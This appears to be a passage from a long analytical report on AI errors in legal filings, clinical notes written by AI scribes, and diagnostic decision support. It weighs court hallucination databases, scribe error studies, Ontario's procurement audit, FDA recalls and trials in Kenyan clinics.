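Figures from other countries are too small or too old to settle this. National Magazine (2026) reports that Canadian courts flagged fictitious citations in seven decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to 13 April. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 180, but the count stops before the fall in Charlotin's data became clear. In Britain, a barrister's list of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

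Many entries in Charlotin's database do not record a punishment. Of the 50 January decisions, 21 record a warning. Vaquill downloaded the data in October and found that, of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

### The missing denominator

The database can't show how often filings contain invented law. Clio, which sells software to law firms, makes a rough estimate in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* by dividing some 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 by about 955 documented hallucination cases, which gives one for every 41,000. This is reassuring only if courts catch nearly all the invented law. Most of those 40 million cases also probably never involved an AI-drafted brief, so the figure is a poor measure of the risk when a lawyer does use AI.

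A better denominator would be the number of AI-assisted filings, but nobody can count those reliably. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 127,518 civil complaints from four county courts. In Santa Clara County, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. But in one sample of the county's complaints, the detector flagged about 10% at one setting and about 98% at another. The researchers therefore calibrated their estimates against documented hallucination cases, and they trust the results more for a whole population of filings than for any single one. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

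Researchers could avoid the detection problem by looking up every citation in a random sample of briefs, whether or not AI was used to write them. Nobody seems to have published such an audit, although the sample wouldn't need to be enormous. If ten of 1,000 briefs cited an invented case, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. CourtListener's free lookup service could do the first pass by comparing the citations with the more than 18 million it holds. People would then have to check the ones it couldn't find.

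There is some evidence that judges don't catch everything. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a January 2026 case, the judge gave a warning without establishing whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through his own automated checker, which found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations. He noticed the case only because the judge had raised the subject.

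### Who gets caught

People without lawyers account for most of the US entries, 885 of the 1,492 that Vaquill counted in October. But entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI caused or was suspected of causing. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defendant's in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts faulted in four cases within 30 days.

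Small firms make up 90% of those caught, but that doesn't show they are more careless than large firms. If they also wrote 90% of all AI-assisted filings, they would be no worse than anyone else, and their share may well be high because Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small practices. Small firms do have fewer people to check a draft, and she cites time pressure and thin support as reasons for relying on AI. The sample also contains large firms, including two with more than 1,000 lawyers.

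Firms that ban ChatGPT may miss a good part of the problem. Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT. In Vaquill's larger count, 117 entries involving US lawyers named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and some 30 to 40 named a product sold specifically to lawyers. Most entries don't identify the tool.

The signature on a filing protects courts less when the signer has no legal training. People who represent themselves often don't know that AI can invent cases, and they can't easily afford the databases that would reveal it. They also risk less punishment. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 New York cases in a year with false material in filings, six of them involving people without lawyers, and found that judges weren't imposing big fines on non-lawyers.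 That leniency seems fair to beginners, but it leaves more of the checking to everyone else. Federal records show that self-represented people's share of civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, was about 11% for many years and rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

### Are the tools getting better?

Charlotin's explanation for the fall in cases, that models have improved, is hard to reconcile with the best experiment on the question, described earlier. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's rate of invented or mismatched citations fell sharply until mid-2024, then rose from 1.23% to 6.57% by GPT-5.1. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The researchers modelled their prompts on filings that had got people into trouble. Their error count leaves out real cases cited for something those cases never decided, so these are minimum rates.

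Newer models also gave the reader more to check, because they cited more cases per document. The cases were also less well known. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. Citing lesser-known cases may well improve the arguments, since the most relevant precedent is often obscure, but a lawyer who has never heard of a case can't tell from memory that something is wrong with it.

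The experiment ended with a model from late 2025, so it can't show whether the models of 2026 explain the fall in the courts. They may, since 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations, even from memory, in NitiBench+, the 2026 test on Thai law. A tool connected to a case database can also rely less on memory.

Such a connection doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. The 17% to 33% hallucination rate quoted earlier for legal research tools comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. That figure is now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes a more recent failure in *United States v. Farris*, where a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw product that the lawyer had apparently used after August 2025. The case shows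 that the newer tool can still fail, but not how often.

More recent testing covers errors that a citation lookup can't find. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested AI-written briefs in 2026. Hicks reports that briefs from even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A citator, a database of how later courts have treated each case, can catch the decisions that were set aside, but only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice the needless concessions and missing arguments.

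Human lawyers also concede too much and forget good arguments, so a fair test would have them write the same briefs under the same conditions. Without that comparison, a lawyer can use Harvey's findings to decide what to look for in a draft, but not whether to write the draft without AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of filings that have real citations and confident language, but no lawyer seems to have engaged with the record. A judge may find such a brief unhelpful without being able to point to a false sentence in it.

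### Caught, but at whose expense?

Courts find false citations, name the lawyers responsible and sometimes fine them, and the number of cases now seems to be falling. An optimist could conclude that litigation is coping fairly well with a new source of error. A pessimist would reply that in every case in the database, the first check failed and other people had to spend time making up for it.

Both are partly right. The legal system is probably good at catching invented cases when lawyers on both sides have time to read each other's briefs. But Liu and colleagues cite several courts that consider opponents, clerks and judges badly placed to do this, and one judge who called it an "enormous waste of judicial resources".

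In March 2026 a federal court in Oregon ordered a lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs for filing AI-generated errors. OPB describes the amount as a possible record. The case appears to be *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the largest entry for a US lawyer in Vaquill's count. In *Couvrette*, after someone noticed the fake cases, the filers deleted them but kept the statements of law the cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up.

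Orders of that size are rare, and ordinary fines give lawyers little financial reason to check. About 27% of the US lawyer entries record a payment, with a median of $3,000. If one AI-drafted brief in ten contained a fabricated citation and someone noticed half of them, a lawyer who never checked would pay about $40 per brief on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.27 × $3,000), much less than the cost of an hour's work. The rare six-figure order raises that average, and most lawyers presumably care more about their reputation and licence than about $40. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, for example, a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. But the usual fines look too small if they are meant to cover the harm to others.

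Opposing counsel can also miss errors. In the *Noland* appeal, they responded without noticing that quotations were fabricated. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case in June 2026 after finding that both sides had used AI. If both sides rely on AI to read the cited cases, the judge may be the first person to read them.

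Judges make these mistakes too. In October 2025 two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI on rulings the judges had since withdrawn. Saxena reports that more than 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once, though that use may not include drafting decisions. An error in a ruling is more serious than one in a brief because it can decide a case and other lawyers may later cite it. Judges normally check the parties' filings, but here the parties have to find the judge's mistake, and the side that won has little reason to mention it.

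### The quotation marks came off

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware case in which Will described the lawyer's duty, checks caught one kind of error more easily than another. The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026 in a dispute over payment of legal fees. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise the text and hadn't verified the citations, and he filed a corrected version.

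In the corrected brief, the plaintiffs' lawyer had removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. For example, he still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real 2002 decision, for the principle that people who manage an organisation on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. Will read *Perconti* and found that it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. The defendants had to write to the court again to point out the remaining errors. The plaintiffs' lawyer then complained that they should have discussed the matter with him first. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations to a court.

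According to Brinsa, the lawyer, Richard Rollo, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, which he used to help draft the brief. He assigned the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without looking at the cited cases himself. His firm had a written policy that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. In November 2026 Will fined Rollo $2,500 but spared the firm because of those safeguards. She didn't order him to take a course on AI because he had already taken several and helped to train others.

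This is one case, but it counts against the idea that lawyers file false citations mainly because nobody has told them about hallucinations. It also shows how much work a single brief can cause. Will decided the fee dispute in the plaintiffs' favor on 2 February, 11 days after the brief arrived. Dealing with the AI errors took until November and required a letter from the defendants about the corrected brief, an eight-page order, and sworn statements from Rollo and his firm.

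Lawmakers and courts are trying to specify what a filer must check. In 2026 Florida changed its court rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). This rule is more specific than Rule 11's requirement of a reasonable inquiry, and harder to satisfy by glancing at the draft. A New York bill introduced in November would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated authority in a ruling when the error is material. It expressly covers false descriptions of real decisions.

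Florida's wording is less clear on that point. "Accurately cited" could mean that a case must support the claim attached to it, in which case a filer has to read the case. It could also mean only that the name, court and page must be right. A database lookup would then be enough, and Rollo's citation of *Perconti* could have met the requirement.

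## Clinical notes written by AI scribes

No opposing party checks a clinical note, as one might a court filing. The clinician who signs the note is usually the last person who can compare it with what the patient said, and everyone who treats the patient later relies on it. A clinician who uses an AI scribe has to check the note instead of writing it.

### From the recording to the record

Fox and colleagues ran test consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, a clinician asked a patient with chest pain about allergies, and the answer was inaudible on the recording. One scribe wrote that the patient was allergic to aspirin. Doctors often give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might wrongly withhold it.

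A scribe first turns the recording into a transcript. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that one scribe transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach drug, as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. A doctor will probably notice that, and many transcript errors never reach the note. For *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes. Four produced transcripts, which averaged 13.9 errors that could have affected the note. Only about a fifth of those errors did.

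Next, a language model writes the note from the transcript. Anderson and colleagues found about 16 errors per note, and speech recognition accounts for only about three, so most errors seem to enter at this step. The model has to select what matters and which statements to treat as true. In one of Fox's consultations, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the splint. Uncertainty may also make a visit harder to summarise. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven scribes on consultations between actors. The median number of errors was zero for a headache with a clear diagnosis and plan, and five for a rash that needed further tests.

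The clinician then reviews the draft, edits it and signs. A clinician who remembered the chest-pain patient's answer could delete the aspirin allergy. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) points out that omissions may be the hardest errors to find, because the clinician has to recall what is missing, perhaps after seeing several more patients. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), physicians assessed some of their own drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit.

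Klang (2026) warns that small errors in a signed note can compound, because people and software copy the note, summarise it, turn it into billing codes and feed it to other AI tools. Copying was common long before AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found 54% to 78% duplication across successive hospital notes. An invented aspirin allergy could therefore turn up in several notes and look as if several doctors had confirmed it. An AI checker that treats the patient's record as true, like the hospital system described earlier, would then accept the allergy.

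### Adoption and time saved

About three in ten American physicians now seem to use scribes. In a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, 29% used scribes or similar voice tools in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. A 2026 American Medical Association survey found that 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, according to *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* from Becker's Physician Leadership. Adoption can be much faster within one organisation. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* reports that the share of outpatient consultations using a scribe rose from 2.7% to about 31% in the 16 months to December 2025.

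AI scribes save clinicians a modest amount of time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3). For a doctor who sees 20 patients in those eight hours, that is 48 seconds per patient. This figure already accounts for any checking the doctors did, so one more minute of checking per note would eliminate the saving.

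Savings were somewhat larger in other settings. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of about 73 seconds per patient, or 28%. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a study in which clinicians saved two minutes per appointment. But *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) reports that a randomised trial of two scribes had mixed results on time. Both scribes improved some measures of burnout but still produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

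AI scribes don't increase the number of documents the way AI drafting can increase the number of legal briefs, because every visit already needed a note. Clinicians could use the time saved to see more patients, but the increase so far is small. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a multisite study that found about one extra visit every two weeks. There may be more text to check, though. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, reports on a study in which doctors spent modestly less time on notes, but the notes became longer. The main question in medicine is therefore whether clinicians catch the errors in the notes they sign, rather than whether they have too many notes.

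### How Ontario approved 20 scribes

Doctors and clinics in Ontario can buy a scribe from any of 20 vendors approved by Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how those vendors qualified.

Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Nine of the 20 approved scribes invented content, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Some notes included a finding of "no masses", although nobody in the recordings discussed masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both. Every approved scribe made at least one of these kinds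 of error.

These numbers count vendors, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Two recordings are too few to estimate any scribe's error rate, and one indistinct drug name could have caused all 12 drug errors. But the test may also have made the scribes look more accurate than they are. Vendors produced the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor points out that vendors could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. The approved list took effect in April 2025, so newer versions of the scribes may do better or worse.

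Accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points in the scoring (4%), while a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). Approved vendors averaged 12 points for accuracy and 136 for local presence. There was no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could get zero for it and still reach the pass mark of 371. A vendor with no points for local presence would have needed full marks on everything else to pass.

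These weights meant that a scribe could fail the accuracy test completely and still win approval, though a government may have good reasons to favour local suppliers. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave them enough. The mandatory stage did require comprehensive notes, but vendors only had to attest that their scribes produced them. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future AI procurements and to consider live demonstrations.

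The government has responded to concerns about errors by saying that clinicians review every note. OntarioMD, which advised on the procurement, issued guidelines for that review, but doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had done it. The auditor recommended requiring vendors to enforce such a confirmation, and Supply Ontario said it would look into whether this was feasible. A compulsory tick box would remind doctors to read the note but, like a lawyer's signature on a brief, would be weak evidence that they had read it carefully.

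Rejecting all 20 scribes might not have protected patients, because Ontario's clinics can also buy scribes that aren't on the list. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) quotes a warning, made in response to the audit, against pushing clinicians towards unmanaged consumer tools. A list with a stricter accuracy test would address both worries.

### Errors in the drafts

Researchers have tested other scribes more thoroughly, mostly on simulated visits.

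| Study | Consultations | Scribes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 142 recorded, simulated or scripted; no live clinic visits | 3 | 31.3% of 565 notes had a confirmed error |
| Anderson and colleagues | 14 simulated | 5 | 26.3% of key facts missing or wrong |
| Biro | 11 real visits, re-enacted from scripts | 2 | 70% of 44 notes had an error |
| Draper and colleagues | 8 simulated | 7 | No scribe was free of errors |
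| Taylor | Real visits | 1 | 5.3% of 356 notes had an error that could cause serious harm |

The percentages measure different things, and reviewers' standards alone can change a rate severalfold, as Fox's own notes showed. Anderson's 26.3% is a share of the facts that experts thought a note should contain, not a share of notes. A free scribe that got 46.1% of those facts wrong raised the average, while the four commercial scribes averaged about 21%.

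Fox's study is the most recent, with notes from June and August 2026, and gives the fullest account of what goes wrong. In ten consultations where the transcript showed no physical examination, two of the three scribes recorded examination findings. During one telephone call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still included a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. A later doctor could easily mistake the patient's own description for something a colleague had seen.

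The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note halved the dose. Invented names and sexes were another large group. One scribe named a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand, because the real name was inaudible. The test probably exaggerates this problem, because the scribes had no patient records, which many clinics would supply. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of faulty notes from 31.3% to 24.8%.

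Fox and colleagues decline to rank the three scribes, whose rates ranged from 21% to 42% of notes. The comparison wouldn't be fair because one scribe received transcripts while the other two received audio.

Omissions are usually more common than inventions but individually less serious. In Draper's study, omissions made up 83.8% of errors. Doctors rated only 5.3% of omissions as severe, compared with 18.8% of inventions, but omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of the severe errors. A doctor who looked only for invented content would therefore miss most of the severe errors.

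The Davis pilot is the only study in the table whose reviewers had been in the room with the patient. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of these, invented content in 11.5%, and material from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. They had no concerns about just over two-thirds of the notes they assessed. The serious errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes.

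These rates are lower than in most of the simulations, but the physicians could report only the errors they noticed. If they overlooked half of the omissions, the true omission rate would be twice as high. They were also volunteers, and most assessed fewer notes than the researchers had requested.

### Scribes compared with clinicians

Clinicians also forget details and make mistakes in their notes, so the errors in AI drafts don't show that AI scribes make notes worse. In the largest comparison, researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. Human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*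 (2026).

The AI scribes struggled most with background noise and masks, The Hospitalist reports. But NEJM Clinician notes that only one visit had background noise and only one had masks, so those two cases may simply have been harder to write up. The human note-writers also had an advantage because they did not work under real-world constraints, which a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026) lists among the study's limitations. A clinician who can concentrate on a recording will presumably write a better note than one with patients waiting.

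A small study of real appointments found the opposite. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, with one note in each pair written by a clinician and the other by a scribe. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 for quality, and the clinicians' averaged 34.6. The scribe's notes were better mainly in thoroughness and organisation, and were slightly less accurate (4.67 out of 5, compared with 4.83). Eighteen pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the clinicians wrote their notes in normal practice, and those are the notes a scribe would replace.

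*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, the vendor study mentioned earlier, also used real visits. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues took 97 recordings from the database of Suki, a company that sells a scribe. For each visit, a specialist who had not been present wrote a note from the recording and transcript. The study found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes, but reviewers who didn't know which note was which still preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%.

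Suki's researchers had an interest in a result that favored their product, so their finding that its notes contained more invented content than the physicians' notes is fairly credible. The physicians' 20% is less certain because only five people, one per specialty, wrote all the comparison notes. They also worked from recordings, so the study doesn't measure how often doctors invent or misremember things when they write up their own visits.

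Scribes may prevent some of those mistakes. Some physicians surveyed for *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) said a scribe reduced the errors they made while typing and listening at the same time, though others worried about its accuracy. Human notes leave things out too, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. Evidence so far from real visits suggests that scribes write fuller notes than clinicians but include somewhat more false information.

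### After the signature

None of the studies in the table measured how many errors remained after doctors signed the notes. Signed notes could contain few errors if doctors read the drafts carefully, or nearly as many as the drafts if they don't.

If 5.3% of all 7,545 notes in the Davis pilot contained a potentially serious error, as in the assessed sample, that would be about 400 notes. If the physicians caught 80% of those errors, about 80 signed notes would still contain one. If they caught only a third, as doctors did with faulty drafts of patient messages, about 270 would. The Davis physicians may have caught more than a third, since they had just seen the patients themselves, but nobody checked whether they did.

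Editing records don't settle how carefully physicians check the drafts. In the 960 Davis notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Many of the untouched notes may have needed no changes, since physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed. The amount of editing also varied by physician. Some changed about 2% of the words on average, while one changed 69%. Some of that editing was probably a matter of style.

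Researchers have begun to compare real AI drafts with the final notes, although *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* says there has been little such work. This comparison can show which errors clinicians corrected, but finding the ones they missed requires the recording of the visit, because an uncorrected error looks the same as a correct sentence in the final note.

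The nearest substitute is research on dictation, in which software types what a doctor says. Anderson and colleagues cite studies that found errors in 4.8% to 71% of signed notes. They also cite a study in which clinically significant errors remained after review by both a professional transcriptionist and a physician. Signing doesn't remove every error, but the range is too wide to predict how many remain in notes from AI scribes. Dictation is also a different task, since the doctor chooses the words and the software only has to recognise them.

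A hospital could measure how many errors remain in signed notes by comparing a random sample of the notes with their recordings. Listening to 300 recordings would take about 67 hours if they averaged 13.4 minutes, as Anderson's simulated visits did. A hospital could spare that time, but GAO notes that some scribes may not store recordings or transcripts. Deleting them protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence of what the patient said.

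Harm to patients is even harder to measure. The severity ratings in these studies are doctors' judgements about what an error *could* do. In Anderson's simulations, the raters thought only one error carried a risk of death. A clinician planned to immediately admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis and start a specific antibiotic, but the free scribe wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would depend on confirming an infection. In a real hospital, the clinician might already have ordered the drug and spoken to the ward, so the false note might have caused no harm. A false allergy in a patient's notes could go unnoticed for years before it affected treatment, and by then few people would think to trace it to a scribe.

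Hospitals would need to record such cases before anyone could count them. In a review of AI chat tools, the inspector general for the US veterans' health system (VA OIG) recommended adding AI risks to existing patient safety programmes and training staff to report safety events that involve AI. The Spanish scribe alone had assisted with 2.33 million consultations by the end of 2025, so someone would probably have noticed frequent and obvious injuries, but rare or delayed ones could easily have been missed.

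## Diagnosis and treatment advice

A doctor can check an AI scribe's note against a conversation that ended minutes ago, but can't check a sepsis warning or a proposed diagnosis this way, because nobody knows the right answer yet. In the experiments described earlier, doctors also often followed faulty advice. Medicine therefore relies heavily on checks of the tools themselves, both before and after they come into use.

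In the US, companies generally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell diagnostic AI as a medical device. For nearly all AI devices, they use a route called 510(k), which requires them to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It doesn't require them to test the product prospectively on people (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). A device can therefore reach hospitals without evidence that it helps patients.

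A clinical trial can provide that evidence, though only for the version of the tool and the clinics it tested. A hospital can also run the tool on its own patients' data, which shows whether the predictions are accurate there but not whether doctors act on them. Once the tool is in use, monitoring can detect a decline in accuracy. A recall corrects or withdraws a faulty product, but only after someone has noticed the fault.

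### Why a good result may not carry over

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, warn that models built on too little data can become specific to one place, its patients and its clinical practices. Suppose a hospital orders a certain blood test only when a doctor suspects sepsis. A model trained there may learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign. In a hospital that runs the test on every emergency patient, the order would be almost useless for predicting sepsis.

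As with the AI checkers described earlier, a larger share of a model's alerts will be false alarms when it is used on a group of patients in which the disease is rarer, even if the model works exactly as before. Doctors may then start ignoring its alerts.

In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias, such as worse predictions for some groups of patients. About a quarter of all US hospitals (65% × 39%) therefore used models without reporting a local accuracy test. Of the hospitals with models, 79% got them from their electronic records supplier. Hospitals that had high operating margins or developed their own models were more likely to test locally, so patients at poorer hospitals probably get less protection.

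These figures show that hospitals have adopted models faster than they have tested them locally, but they don't measure the resulting harm. An untested model may work well, and some uses carry little risk. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that 92% of the hospitals with models used them to predict how inpatients would fare, but 51% also used them for scheduling. Testing may also be catching up. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI, and most evaluated it for both accuracy and bias.

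### Recalls and missing trials

Lee and colleagues checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

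This is consistent with clinical testing catching faults before release, but doesn't prove it, because companies that run trials may also build better products. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. Large companies may also have more customers to notice a fault, while a faulty device used in a few small clinics may never attract attention.

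About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Some of that difference may be because devices cleared after 2022 had not been on the market long enough for a late recall. Still, 96.6% of the AI devices were not recalled in their first year. More worryingly, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

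The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. The study used public records, so other researchers can repeat the count.

### Very hard cases, simulated patients

Evidence that AI can diagnose better than many doctors has also grown stronger. In October 2026, Microsoft published a test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*, using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the 2025 preprint that introduced the test, explains that a doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary and must ask a separate "gatekeeper" model for everything else. The gatekeeper reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next medical test.

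MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases. Generalist physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and internet search, and in 22% without, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a separate set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The Chinese report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026) adds that much of the improvement came from the underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best.

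Specialists, who would normally handle cases this hard, did not take part. They might have done much better than the generalists, but they would have had to be right more than twice as often to match the system. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a smaller advantage in an earlier study, where an OpenAI model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. That result is harder to dismiss as a product of unusual cases.

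Still, a simulation leaves out much of real practice, where patients forget symptoms, test results arrive late, and a doctor may reject the right answer. The journal cases are also all difficult, so they can't show how often the system would order tests for a rare disease in someone with a cold. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

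### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, has tested AI on real patients. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns, provide most of its care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' work as they type, but the officers still make every decision. When an officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or medication, the tool shows a green, yellow or red light. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the officer can choose to read, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge.

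From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers in 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666. In the main study period, officers with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits the raters judged to have a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 50%.

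The tool alone wasn't enough. In the first month, officers left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see them, and the fall in treatment errors was small enough to be due to chance. Penda then coached its officers, recruited enthusiastic colleagues to champion the tool and showed officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%.

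OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the notes, and officers with AI wrote longer ones, so better record-keeping may explain some of the apparent improvement in care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

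A later randomised trial measured patient outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and had experts judge whether treatment failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that AI prevented treatment failures, although experts rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans better than the control group's.

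The experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed only 19.5% of the warnings and ignored 23.2%. In this setting, the larger problem seems to have been that officers neglected good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool. With roughly 4,700 patients in the AI group, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one in 1,600 for the rate of such harm, assuming the reviewers would have recognised it. Agweyu and colleagues note that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare outcomes such as death.

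### The cost of waiting

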